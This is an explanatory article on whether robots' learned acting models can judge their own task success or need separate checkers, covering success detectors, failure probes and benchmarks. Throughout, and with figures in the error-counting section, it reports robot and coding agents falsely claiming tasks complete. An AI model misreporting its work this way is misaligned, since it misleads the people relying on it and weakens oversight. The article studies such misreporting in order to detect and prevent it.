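# Can a robot's acting model judge whether its own task succeeded?

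## How a robot comes to report that a task is done

A growing number of robots use learned models, neural networks trained on text, images and recordings of robot motion, to follow instructions in ordinary language. Such a robot must decide when to stop. Its report that the task is done is a completion claim, and whatever decides whether the task succeeded is the verifier. The verifier can be a program, a person or a second model, but very often it is the same model that chose the actions. Robot agents often claim success falsely, and researchers, mostly since 2025, have been studying whether the acting model can judge its own work or whether a separate checker should do it. This judgement concerns a physical outcome, such as whether the cup ended up in the drawer, not the earlier choice of which motion to try.

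### From instruction to claim

When a robot is told to "put the cup in the drawer and close it", the part of the system that moves the arm is typically a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models that read images and text and write text, so that they could also write motions as strings of whole numbers. Three numbers give the change in the gripper's position, three the change in its rotation, and one its extension, each sorted into one of 256 bins. The largest version ran at one to three commands a second, so fetching the cup takes many small movements. None of those seven numbers indicates whether the cup is in the drawer. For that, RT-2 has an eighth number, a terminate command that the model should output when the task has succeeded.

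Many systems place a planner above the VLA. The planner is a language or vision-language model that splits the task into steps and calls the VLA or programmed skills to carry them out. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) presents a clear example, named Pigey. On a real arm, Pigey's planner has five tools: look at the scene, pick up a named object, drop it above a named place, run the VLA on a short command, and declare the task done. Only the planner has the full instruction, and the VLA receives a fragment such as "close the drawer".

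For the cup errand, a planner of this kind might get a camera image, pick up the cup, release it over the open drawer, use the VLA to close the drawer, and get another image. After each call, Pigey's planner receives a wrist-camera image, the gripper's pose and opening, a flag for whether the gripper holds anything, and a list of the objects in view. It then chooses the next call. The run ends when the planner calls "Done" or uses up its budget of calls. "Done" is a tool call like the others, so the model that planned every step also reports that the task is complete.

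Pigey counts a pick as successful only if the gripper-width sensor registers an object, even when the grasping software reports success. This is an action-level check, which tests whether one motion worked. A task-level check tests whether the whole task is done, for example whether a cup is in the drawer and the drawer is shut. The robot can pass the first check and fail the second if it grasps the cup properly but lets go a little early and closes the drawer without the cup inside.

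### Models that give no verdict

Many VLAs have no equivalent of RT-2's terminate command. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) notes that many map images and instructions to actions but have no explicit way to decide when the current instruction is complete. Such a model keeps producing motions for as long as it runs, so a timer, a planner or a person has to end the attempt.

The rule for ending a run can strongly affect how often a robot succeeds. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested CLIPort, an earlier policy that picks and places objects from a language command and never ends its own run. In simulation, they stopped the same policy either after 15 steps or when an oracle signalled that the task was complete. On plain pick-and-place, it succeeded in 24% of episodes with the step limit and 74% with the oracle. On putting all the blocks in one bowl, the figures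 were 32% and 94%. Presumably a robot that keeps moving after it has succeeded often undoes its own work.

Adding a planner gives more options for when the VLA should hand back control. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares a fixed interval, a success detector, and a running time that the planner predicts when it issues the command. The predicted time did worst, probably because a VLA's execution time varies too much between runs to predict. The success detector had access to the simulator's hidden state, so its result shows the benefit of nearly perfect detection rather than of detection from camera images. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a planner directs a VLA, and ending a sub-task too early or too late counts as a success-detection failure. The rate of such failures was 6% with a general-purpose planner and 4% with one built for robotics. Google DeepMind has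 since advertised "success tracking" as a capability of *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a planner that hands motor execution to any VLA.

### Where the practice came from

Success detectors for robots are older than language-model planners, but earlier planners of this kind proceeded as if every step had worked. In 2022, Huang and colleagues combined the two by writing the detector's result into the planner's prompt after each step. In 120 trials on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the planner without feedback (a system named SayCan) averaged 30.8% success, and the version with success feedback averaged 48.7%. On drawer tasks where people deliberately made steps fail, success rose from zero to 44.4%.

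In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model, on short video clips paired with questions of the form "Did the robot successfully…?" and answers from human raters. For real manipulation tasks, the researchers counted an episode as a success if the model answered no for the first clip and yes for the last. Most of the separate judges now in use are based on this method, though not necessarily on its code. But in a survey of 64 benchmarks for digital agents and robots, *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found only three that explicitly test whether an agent can verify outcomes.

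### Five degrees of separation

Systems differ in how separate the verifier is from the acting model, which is the VLA or planner whose decisions produced the behaviour. In a system like Pigey, the acting model is the planner, at least for a verdict on the whole task. We can distinguish five arrangements, ordered from least separate to most separate.

1. The verdict is an output of the acting model itself. RT-2's terminate number belongs here. So does the stop signal in *SurgeCount* (2026), a robot system for counting surgical sponges, which adds a single output to a VLA called π0 and declares a subtask complete after ten consecutive stop signals. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, add two numbers to each motion, one for stopping and one for failure. A low stop value means carry on. A high stop value means success if the failure value is low, and a failure beyond recovery if it is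 high.
2. The same model gives the verdict in the same session, with its plan and its record of the attempt still in front of it. Pigey's planner does this when it looks at the last image and calls "Done".
3. The same model judges in a fresh context, a new session that holds none of the plans, reasoning or history of the one that acted. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, set this up for Codex, a coding agent that they connected to a robot. They showed the final camera frames from its episodes to a new session of the same underlying model.
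4. A different model judges the same images. *FailBench* (2026) evaluates thirteen such judges, some of them general vision-language models and some purpose-built failure detectors.
5. The verifier has different evidence. This may be a second camera, a reading from the gripper, or a person who pulls the drawer open. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, presents a judge that takes ten frames of the attempt and, where they exist, final frames from auxiliary cameras, so it can sit at either of the last two degrees depending on the robot.

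One system can occupy several of these positions at once. Pigey's planner judges the picture in its own session, while the gripper sensor supplies evidence that no camera frame contains. The ordering also combines who judges with what evidence they have, although the two can vary separately. A fresh session usually loses the history and sees fewer images, so if it does better or worse, the cause could be either the change of judge or the change in evidence. A more distant judge is also not necessarily independent. Chen, Yang and colleagues warn that even architecturally separate judges may make correlated errors if they share sensors, model backbones or training data, meaning that they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

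A stop output reflects the examples it learned from. *SurgeCount* takes its labels from human-operated demonstrations, marking the last ten frames of each subtask "stop" and every earlier frame "continue". These labels teach the model what the end of a subtask looks like, but they don't obviously teach it to tell whether the motion worked. Liu and colleagues address this by also training on failed attempts, the stretches just before a human operator took over, and the recoveries that followed. They exclude the failed motions from what the model imitates, so that it learns to recognise failures without learning to perform them.

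### Counting the errors

A verifier can accept a failed attempt, which is a missed failure, or reject a successful one, which is a false alarm. As an example with invented counts, suppose a robot tries the cup errand 100 times and claims completion whenever its verifier accepts the attempt.

| What happened | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in drawer, drawer shut | 76 | 4 | 80 |
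| Anything else | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The verifier is right 82 times out of 100, but answering "success" every time would be right 80 times. Balanced accuracy corrects for the imbalance between successes and failures by averaging the share of successes judged correctly (76 of 80, or 95%) and the share of failures judged correctly (6 of 20, or 30%). The verifier scores 0.625 on this measure, compared with 0.50 for guessing. *FailBench* reports balanced accuracy for this reason, and so do Du and colleagues.

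The same table yields two figures that are easy to confuse. Of the 90 completion claims, 14 are false, or about 16%. Of the 20 failed attempts, 14 end in a claim, or 70%. The first figure tells the owner how far to trust a robot that reports success. The second shows how good the verifier is at catching failure, and it doesn't depend on how often the robot fails. If *s* is the robot's success rate, *m* the share of failures that the verifier misses and *a* the share of successes that it rejects, then

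share of claims that are false = (1 − *s*)*m* / [(1 − *s*)*m* + *s*(1 − *a*)].

If the same verifier is used on a harder task, where the robot succeeds 30% of the time instead of 80%, the share of completion claims that are false rises from 16% to about 63%, even though the verifier is no worse. A robot's high success rate can therefore hide a poor verifier. The gap between the share of claims that are false and the share of failures that end in a claim is also large in real measurements. Bai and colleagues found that 26.0% of completion claims by Claude Code, another coding agent connected to a robot, were false, while 82.1% of its failed episodes ended in a claim. For Codex, the figures were 21.8% and 70.9%. Both agents succeeded in roughly seven out of ten simulated episodes.

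Those numbers are meaningful because Bai and colleagues did not end an episode when the agent reached the goal, and never showed the agents the scorer's verdict. An episode ended when the agent declared completion, gave up, or ran out of turns or time (30 minutes). A failed episode without a claim of completion therefore isn't always a failure that the agent recognised, since sometimes the agent ran out of time.

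A robot can also complete its task and then run out of steps without reporting anything, an outcome that has no cell in a two-by-two table. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored 20 models in simulated houses, first on whether the world ended in the right state and then on whether the model also gave a correct final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but scored 37.1% and 17.4% when the report was required. InternVL's drop came largely from episodes in which it used up its steps without reporting anything. A benchmark that records only overall success would not distinguish these episodes from ones in which the robot failed at the task itself.

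### What hangs on the verdict

Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight. In use, they are rarely equally harmful, and the harm depends on what happens next.

The most immediate use of a success judgment is deciding whether to retry. When Pigey can't verify a pick, it tries once more and then hands the job to the VLA. A false alarm sends the robot back for a cup it has already put away, which wastes time and gives it another chance to knock something over. A missed failure is harder to notice. Huang and colleagues observed that their detector's false negatives (successes judged as failures) led to additional retries, while its false positives (failures judged as successes) left the planner with incorrect information about the scene.

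In a task with several steps, judging that one step is done also triggers the next. *SeqVLA* (2025) describes a VLA with an extra output between 0 and 1 for whether to continue the current subtask. When the value drops below 0.2, the robot stops, returns to its home position and receives the next instruction. With the threshold at 0.1, the robot rarely stopped, and with the threshold too high, it stopped early and erratically. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and the right setting depends on which error would interfere less with the next step. If the next step is closing a drawer, for example, stopping too early may cause the robot to close it on the cup it was handling.

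The robot also reports the result to the person who asked for the task. Reporting "done" ends the episode, so no later step will expose a missed failure unless someone opens the drawer. If the robot wrongly reports a failure, it apologizes or asks for help unnecessarily.

Judgments of task success have the most far-reaching effects when they are used to label training data. Many recordings of robot manipulation lack a label for whether the task succeeded, and Chen built RoboJev to supply it. Du and colleagues also intended their detector to provide a reward signal for training robots and a way to evaluate them. A wrong label in a training set can affect more than a single task, because it can teach the next version of the robot to repeat the failure. Chen, Yang and colleagues point to a worse case, in which the acting model and the verifier share an error and repeated rounds of training reinforce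 it. They recommend that later evaluations check any apparent improvement against observed task outcomes.

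## The case for letting the acting model judge itself

After a robot tries to put a cup in a drawer and shuts it, the last camera image shows a shut drawer whether the cup is inside or on the floor behind the table. A judge that receives only that image has almost no evidence of whether the task succeeded. The acting model had the cup in view when the gripper opened, and it also has the original request, any correction the user made partway through, and a record of what it tried. This is probably the best argument for letting it give the verdict, since some outcomes can only be seen by following the attempt.

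Another argument is that acting already requires some judgment of success. A policy that must choose between lifting the cup and grasping again needs some internal representation of whether the gripper is holding the cup. If that is right, the policy already does much of the judging, and the designer only has to extract the result. This would also avoid running a second model or mounting an extra sensor.

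Researchers have tried several ways to get a judgment of success from the robot's own models. Some train policies to predict how much of the task is left, some have a planner watch the task on video, and some attach small classifiers to a VLA's internal activations. The results are often good, but in the best-known ones the judging model was not quite the same as the acting model.

### Predicting how much work is left

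*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on recordings of robots doing tasks. The model learned to copy the recorded actions, as RT-2 does, and to predict how many timesteps remained until the recording reached its goal. The timestep labels need no extra annotation, because each frame's distance from the end of the recording is known.

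Let *d* be the number of remaining steps that the model expects, given the current image and the instruction. The system then derives two signals from it:

reward for a motion = *d* before the motion − *d* after it

success = 1 if *d* ≤ *s*, where *s* is a very small number of steps.

If a motion reduces *d* from 40 to 35, for example, the reward is 5. If the robot drops the cup and *d* jumps to 60, the reward is negative. The robot uses these rewards to practise by trial and error, and each episode ends when *d* falls to the threshold.

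On a real tabletop where robots push blocks on instruction, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from roughly 62% to 87%, while adding only about 3% more relevant episodes. Quadrupling the demonstrations without practice made almost no difference. The researchers then replaced the blocks with a toy banana, which was absent from the robot data, and about eight hours of practice on two robots raised success from about 63% to 85%. One person could supervise several robots because nobody had to score the attempts.

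Their traces of *d* over single episodes bear more directly on self-judgement. In a simulated task, one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. The predicted count rose when the robot dropped the peg, and stayed high when it picked the peg up at an angle that couldn't fit. The count fell when the robot dropped the peg again, because it could then grasp the peg properly. In another episode, the socket began to slip out of the left gripper. The slip was barely visible from one wrist camera and invisible from every other view, but the model's prediction immediately spread over a wide range of possible recovery times. These are selected examples, but they illustrate what a judge that runs at every step can detect.

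The policy's improvement shows only that the signal was useful on average, not that it rarely accepted a failure. Training can tolerate a fair number of wrong verdicts, but a robot that reports to its owner needs a more reliable judge. The judge was also a separate copy of the model. Ghasemipour and colleagues initialised both the policy and the judge from checkpoints of the same first training stage, then froze the judge so that its standard wouldn't shift as the policy learned. Finally, success in the peg task required the peg to reach the end of the socket, which none of the cameras could show, so the researchers had to add a bonus to the reward when the simulated peg got there.

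In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further towards putting both jobs in one network. Their model, VLAC, outputs either a motion or a judgement depending on the prompt. To judge progress, it takes two images and the instruction, and outputs a signed number for how much further along the task is in the second image than in the first. The labels are again based on elapsed time. For frames *i* and *i* + Δ*t* of a video with *T* frames, the label is Δ*t*/(*T* − *i*), the share of the remaining time that passes between them. In a 100-frame video, the label for frames 40 and 70 is 30/60, or half of the remaining time.

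VLAC also has a "done" output, which it learned from single frames. Zhai and colleagues labelled frames from the first 80% of each video as not done and frames from the last 5% as done. They left the frames in between unlabelled because they couldn't tell exactly when each task was complete. They trained VLAC on more than 4,000 hours of video, most of it showing people rather than robots.

On four real tasks, such as unfolding a mat and scooping rice, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes, though each success rate was measured over only ten trials. A single VLAC model can both act and judge, but in the robot experiments a version with 8 billion parameters judged the actions of a version with 2 billion.

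VLAC gives some evidence that acting and judging draw on the same knowledge. Zhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version to act on five tasks, with and without the earlier training on judging progress. Average success was 75% with that training and 16% without it. The version without it often failed to track the state of the task, and would go on to the placing motion after failing to grasp the object. Judging whether a task succeeded also requires tracking its state. The comparison probably overstates the effect of learning to judge, though, because the same pretraining also exposed the model to a lot of robot data.

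### Progress or merely motion?

If nearly every training recording ends in success, the data gives the model little basis for distinguishing a finished motion from a successful task. The model could learn that an arm which has moved to the drawer, opened its gripper and pulled back is nearly finished. On the cup errand, it would then give a high progress score even if the cup had fallen on the way. VLAC is quite vulnerable to this problem because Zhai and colleagues assume that each training video shows a successful and efficient execution and that progress increases with time.

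The researchers do add examples to break the link between progress and time. They show some pairs of frames in reverse order, so the model has to output negative progress. Pairs that differ in less than 1% of pixels get a label of zero, and so do the roughly 5% of pairs that the researchers match with an instruction from another video. All of these help, but none is a failed attempt. Playing a success backwards teaches the model what undoing a task looks like, which is different from going through the whole motion with an empty gripper.

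Testing on failures provides a better reply. Zhai and colleagues ran VLAC on RoboFAC, a dataset of successful and failed executions, and measured how well its progress estimates followed the order of the frames. A score of 1 means that estimated progress rises steadily through the video and falls steadily when the video runs backwards. Given one reference example of the task, VLAC scored 0.89 on successful videos and 0.44 on failed ones, so its estimates didn't simply track elapsed time. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), which presents a model for physical agents, also shows predicted progress curves that closely match actual progress in sample trajectories that succeed, fail or reverse.

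This is only a partial answer. We can't tell from a gap between two averages how many individual failures a verdict would catch. Failed attempts also tend to involve different motion, such as fumbling and repeated grasps, so a model that tracked only motion might well give them lower scores too. A more useful test would keep the motion nearly constant and vary the outcome, for instance by comparing a smooth placement with the same placement after the cup has slipped out of the gripper. I expect progress models to do worst on such pairs, where the failures most resemble completed tasks.

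### A planner that watches the work

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026 as the successor to ER 1.6, takes the second approach. It is a planner based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and it watches continuous video while the robot works. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes knowing when a task is done as one of the hardest problems in robotics and reports two measurements of how well the model follows a task.

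One of them is progress classification, in which the model sorts video into five bands of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 gets 57.4% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing if the bands are equally common. Many of its errors may be harmless, since mistaking 55% for 65% would rarely change what the robot should do. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can tell a finished task from a nearly finished one, because a cup in a closed drawer and a cup in a slightly open drawer could both fall in the 80–100% band.

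The other measurement, moment-finding, is closer to what judging success requires. The model has to identify when a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy and a mean distance of 0.96 seconds, which is the average gap between the moment the model picks and the true one, not its response time. An error of a second matters a lot when the robot is filling a cup, but hardly at all when the model is judging whether a cup is in a drawer.

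Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, suggests asking ER 2 for the time when the task was successfully completed, or an empty value if it never was. The empty value lets the model report that an attempt failed. Neither published figure measures how often the model misses a failure, which is a separate question from how precisely it times a real completion. Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

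A planner that watches live video must also answer quickly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a test of the earlier planner in which each model ran five times a second on recorded episodes, with a simulated delay before its answers arrived. The model's verdict for each frame was the latest answer that had arrived by then. The paper found that many models think for so long that their answers describe a scene that has already changed.

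ER 2 is a separate model from the VLA that moves the arm. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ER 2 as reasoning about the steps, coordinating with the VLA and tracking progress until the task is done. ER 2 is therefore checking another model's work when it checks whether the VLA closed the drawer, but it is judging the result of its own plan when it decides that the whole errand is complete. Suppose the user asked for the top drawer and ER 2 told the VLA to use the bottom one. The VLA might carry out every step perfectly, and each step would pass. ER 2 still has the original request and could notice the mistake, but only if it correctly interpreted a request it had already misread.

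### Does the VLA check itself?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* makes a stronger claim, that its VLA is implicitly aware of whether the previous subtask succeeded and so doesn't need an explicit success detector. The VLA can write short passages of reasoning in ordinary language before it moves. In one example, a humanoid robot is packing objects into a bag. Once it has grasped a tennis ball, the VLA's written next step changes from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag. When a water bottle slips from the right hand and lands near the left, the next step becomes picking it up with the left hand.

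That seems a fair description of the example, but the evidence is qualitative. The training data would also teach a model to move on to the next step at that point in the sequence after a good grasp, so the informative cases are failed grasps. The slipped bottle is only one such case.

The same team kept explicit success detection in its full system, where the planner decides when to move to the next step. On eight long tasks, the VLA alone with its written reasoning reached progress scores of at most 44%, while the full system often came close to 80%. We can't credit the difference to better success detection, because the planner also made the plans and could search the web. When a general-purpose model did the planning, wrong plans and instructions caused many more failures than ending a subtask at the wrong time.

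Later releases don't obviously take the idea further. In Gemini Robotics 2, the planner tracks progress. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026) presents version 2.5 as a VLA with improved dexterity, reliability and learning speed, but a more reliable VLA doesn't necessarily check its own results.

### Reading trouble from the activations

Most VLAs can't describe what they are doing, so some researchers use a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that predicts an outcome from a model's internal activations. *SAFE* (2025) bases its probe on an observation about π0-FAST, a VLA, in ten long simulated tasks. When the researchers plotted the model's activations in two dimensions, failing runs from different tasks drifted into the same region, while successful runs stayed out of it. One run entered that region at about the time the robot dropped a pot.

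The probe works as follows:

1. At each step, it takes the activations from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into a motion.
2. A network of one or two layers converts them into a failure score. One version adds up the scores over time, and another carries a memory of earlier steps.
3. Training uses successful and failed runs from several tasks. Each run has a single label, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong.
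4. The researchers set an alarm threshold for each point in time using successful runs they had kept aside. The method, conformal prediction, limits false alarms to a chosen rate, say one successful run in ten, provided that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

*SAFE* measures the result by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.50 is guessing. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, the simpler version scored 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new tasks, where the best alternative scored 0.74. The probe adds less than a millisecond per step. It does better than guessing, but a score of 0.78 means it ranks more than one in five such pairs in the wrong order.

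*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a problem with using a single label per run. If a robot drops the cup at step 80, the training method marks the first 79 steps as failure too, although nothing had gone wrong yet. The paper's method contrasts failed runs with successful ones, and steps within the same run with each other, so that the probe learns which actions indicate the failure without anyone labelling individual steps.

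Collecting failures is expensive and can be unsafe, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does without them. It combines two detectors. The first measures how far the VLA's last-layer activations are from those produced by its training data, adjusting for how much each activation normally varies. Many VLAs plan a short stretch of motion, carry out the first part and then plan again, so the second detector compares the unused part of the old plan with the start of the new one. Persistent disagreement between the two plans suggests that the policy is struggling. An alarm goes off if either detector passes its threshold.

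Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two VLAs, using roughly 80 runs for each model. They score each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1.00 when the detector catches every failure without a false alarm. The combination scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA, the smaller model, and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because this measure rises with the share of runs that fail. The detectors increased the time per decision by 2.2% with X-VLA and 1.3% with π0.5.

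Seligmann and colleagues' most important finding for completion claims is that their method can miss failures in which both the activations and the motions stay consistent, such as when a policy confidently stops or ignores the instruction. A robot that sets the cup down next to the drawer, closes the drawer and comes smoothly to rest would be one example. The detectors are good at picking up signs of difficulty, but a robot that falsely claims completion often shows none. They suggest adding a vision-language model that can interpret the scene.

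### When the scene changes

The false-alarm limit in *SAFE* holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. Runs in homes differ because clutter, an unfamiliar cup and a reworded instruction all change the activations, and the probe may then raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters and proposed a partial remedy. They add distracting objects to the scene or paraphrase the instruction, run the unchanged VLA again, and include the new runs when training the probe and setting its threshold.

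The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught. The second column is for a detector that predicts failure every time.

| Setting | Always guess failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

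The varied runs improve the probe in every row. But on the real robot with π0, the improved probe still does much worse than a rule that always predicts failure. The gap is partly due to how the scores are calculated. F1 gives no credit for recognising successes, so always predicting failure scores well when most runs fail. The probes' scores are also averages over nine threshold settings, some of which must do better than the average. Even so, 0.54 is poor for a detector that was given examples of changed scenes.

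The remedy also depends on predicting the changes. The real-robot tests included new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions as well as clutter and new objects, and a household will produce variations that no researcher thought of. Encouragingly, a probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set on real runs, did better than one trained on real runs alone. Training in simulation would at least make it easier to cover more variations.

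### From an internal signal to an honest report

A probe learns from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. The VLA's activations contain a pattern that differs between the two, but the probe learned what the pattern means from the labels, and nothing shows that the VLA itself uses the pattern as a sign of success or failure. It is therefore debatable whether the VLA "knows" it is failing, and even if it does, it doesn't follow that it could tell us if we asked.

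*SAFE* compared the probe with several measures of a VLA's uncertainty about its own output, based on the probabilities it gave to each part of the chosen motion. For OpenVLA on new tasks, these measures scored between 0.50 and 0.54, which is close to guessing, while the probe scored 0.72 to 0.73. So the last layer contained information about failure, but very little of it appeared in the model's confidence about its next move. That confidence isn't a judgment of whether the task succeeded, and the probe studies never asked the VLA for one.

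Another reason for caution is that the reliability of a model's judgment can depend on what it is trained to predict, even when the kind of model and the recordings are the same. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that putting a threshold on the predicted number of remaining steps was significantly more reliable than training the same kind of model to predict success directly.

A designer who wants to use an internal signal has to connect it to the completion claim, for example by blocking "done" while the failure score is above its threshold. Otherwise, the planner above the VLA can report success while the probe detects signs of failure, because the planner never receives the VLA's activations. Even with that connection, if the cup slipped out behind the drawer, where no camera or other sensor could register it, the activations may contain no evidence for a probe to detect.

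## The case for a separate checker

Suppose the robot on the cup errand mistakes a sugar bowl for the cup. It puts the bowl in the drawer and closes the drawer, and every motion goes well. If the same model then judges whether the cup is in the drawer, it will probably repeat the mistake, because the same network is processing much the same images. Its context also contains its own plan and notes, which describe the object in the gripper as a cup.

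A verdict should also compare evidence of what happened with a separate written account of what should have happened, ideally written before the robot moves. A model in the middle of a task easily confuses the two. It might call the "place" tool, get no error, and carry on as if the cup were in the drawer. A designer can give a separate checker the goal and the images, and leave out whatever would encourage it to assume success.

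The claim about misperception is plausible, but none of the experiments below tests whether an acting model repeats its own misperceptions when it judges the result. It may not always do so, because judging can be easier than acting. For example, the robot may have picked out the sugar bowl from across a cluttered table, whereas the final images may show the bowl close up and at rest.

### Another judge or other evidence

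Some people who ask for a separate checker want another judge, meaning the same model with a fresh context or a different model. Others want other evidence, such as images from a second camera or a reading from the gripper, and may not mind which model interprets it.

These remedies suit different errors. A different model might well recognise the sugar bowl from the same images, but it won't help if the cup has fallen out of view. A camera behind the furniture would make the fall obvious, probably even to the model that dropped the cup. The same camera might do little for a model that mistakes sugar bowls for cups, because the model could make the same mistake from both angles.

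Most of the work below adds a separate judge and does not change the robot's sensors, though its designers choose carefully which images and other inputs the judge receives.

### A checker isolated from the planner

*ProactiveVLA* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) publishes the full instructions for a judge of this kind. Its system lets a robot agent practise in simulated scenes before its evaluation. Codex does the planning and can call a VLA whose weights stay fixed. The agent first attempts an assigned task, then spends its remaining budget on goals it sets itself, such as opening a drawer or storing a bowl. It saves what it learns for later tasks, so mistaking a failure for a success would teach it something false. The researchers therefore have a visual checker judge whether the agent achieved the goals it set itself.

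The check works as follows:

1. Before its first action, the agent registers a goal that camera images could confirm or refute.
2. After acting, it moves to a position with a clear view and waits for the image to settle.
3. It files a completion claim, citing the logged calls that carried out the action and the final view. Its own written assessment doesn't count as evidence.
4. The checker receives the goal, the claim, an image from before the action, the results of the relevant actions, and an image from afterwards.
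5. It returns a verdict on each part of the goal, with the supporting evidence, any contradictions and a confidence level.

The checker has no access to the planner's session or the benchmark's own goal, and it is instructed not to infer that goal. The verdicts also don't use the simulator's official success signal.

A part of the goal passes only if a clear change between the images confirms it. It fails if the evidence contradicts the claim or clearly shows that the agent didn't finish. Everything else is uncertain, including cases where something blocks the view or the checker can't identify the object. The whole goal passes only if every part passes, and fails if any part fails. The checker judges the task rather than the agent's honesty, so it returns "failed" even when the agent correctly reports a failure.

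Neither a tool's "success" message nor contact with an object is enough for a pass. The message may mean only that a routine finished. Pigey's grasping software, for example, could report success with nothing in the gripper. Tian and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to have turned a knob and started a stove. If the images show the robot touching the knob but no visible change in the knob or the stove, the checker must answer "failed" or "uncertain". This seems right to me because good and bad attempts both involve touching the knob.

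In the cup errand, the judge might receive one image of a table with a cup and another of a shut drawer with no cup in sight. A yes or no verdict would then be a guess. The rules also allow a verdict of "uncertain", after which the robot would have to open the drawer or supply an image from before it closed. While budget remains, the agent has to keep working on an unverified goal, and after a failed attempt it has to change its approach rather than repeat the same motion.

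The checker isn't completely isolated from the agent, though. The agent still writes the goal and the claim, and it chooses which calls and images to cite. An agent that mistook the sugar bowl for the cup would write a claim about a cup, and the checker would start from that description. The checker would still look at the images afresh, as the design intends, but a confident claim could sway it.

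We also don't know how well the checker works. Tian and colleagues don't identify the model behind it or measure its accuracy. ProactiveVLA averaged 76.4% success on a set of altered manipulation tasks, compared with 72.1% for a similar agent that spent its practice on the assigned task. That comparison tests the whole method, and none of the experiments that remove individual parts remove the checker.

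### The same model with a different prompt

In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) build a similar check without a second model. "System 2" is their name for the high-level planner, which calls ready-made skills such as "navigate" and "pick up". They tested planners on 870 tasks in two household simulators and deliberately made some skills go wrong. In one task, the placement skill drops a plant pot beside the cabinet instead of inside it.

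Failures among models running without a check gave good reason to add one. Across six open models, 47.7% of the 4,813 failed episodes ended because the model stopped too early, and another 30.7% because it used up its budget of actions.

After each navigation or manipulation call, their verifier receives the request, the expected effects, and images from immediately before and after the call. It then judges the call a success, a failure or ambiguous. Tian and colleagues instruct their checker not to rely on success messages, whereas Wei and colleagues remove the messages, so the planner learns only that a call has finished and has to determine the outcome from the images.

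After a verdict of success, the system adds the confirmed effects to its memory. A failure creates an incident that the planner has to deal with. In the plant pot case, the robot looked for the pot, picked it up again and returned to the cabinet. If the result is ambiguous, the system can request another look. If the doubt remains after a limited number of tries, the system can sometimes continue on an assumption, but it keeps the assumption separate from verified facts and can't use it to mark a requirement as complete. It also can't assume success after observing a failure.

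One model with fixed weights does all of these jobs, under different prompts. The verifier is therefore close to the acting model running in a fresh context, with a narrower question and less of the history. If a model's misperceptions come from its weights, this arrangement shouldn't remove them, but it can still remove errors that come from the planner's expectations.

To test the check, Wei and colleagues ran the system without verification or the recovery routines that depend on it. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.8-27B, the larger of the two models they used for this system.

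| Tasks | With verification and recovery | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Failure recovery, BEHAVIOR simulator | 65.4% | 21.5% |
| Failure recovery, ProcTHOR simulator | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| Routine, BEHAVIOR simulator | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Routine, ProcTHOR simulator | 33.1% | 34.6% |

Removing the check and the recovery procedure hurt performance a lot on tasks with something to recover from, at least in BEHAVIOR. On routine tasks, the system did slightly better without them, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Because both were removed together, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from accurate verdicts and how much from having a set procedure for recovery. The simulators also make judging easier than it would be on a real robot. They skip the physics of manipulation and move the object straight to its new position, so few outcomes are likely to be as hard to judge as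 a cup balanced on the edge of a drawer.

### A yes or no between subtasks

*VLA²* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses different models for planning, acting and judging. One language model splits the instruction into subtasks, and OpenVLA carries them out in simulation. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers yes or no to whether the current subtask is complete, and the robot doesn't move on to the next one until the answer is yes. The researchers trained this verifier on segments of simulator video they had labelled by hand.

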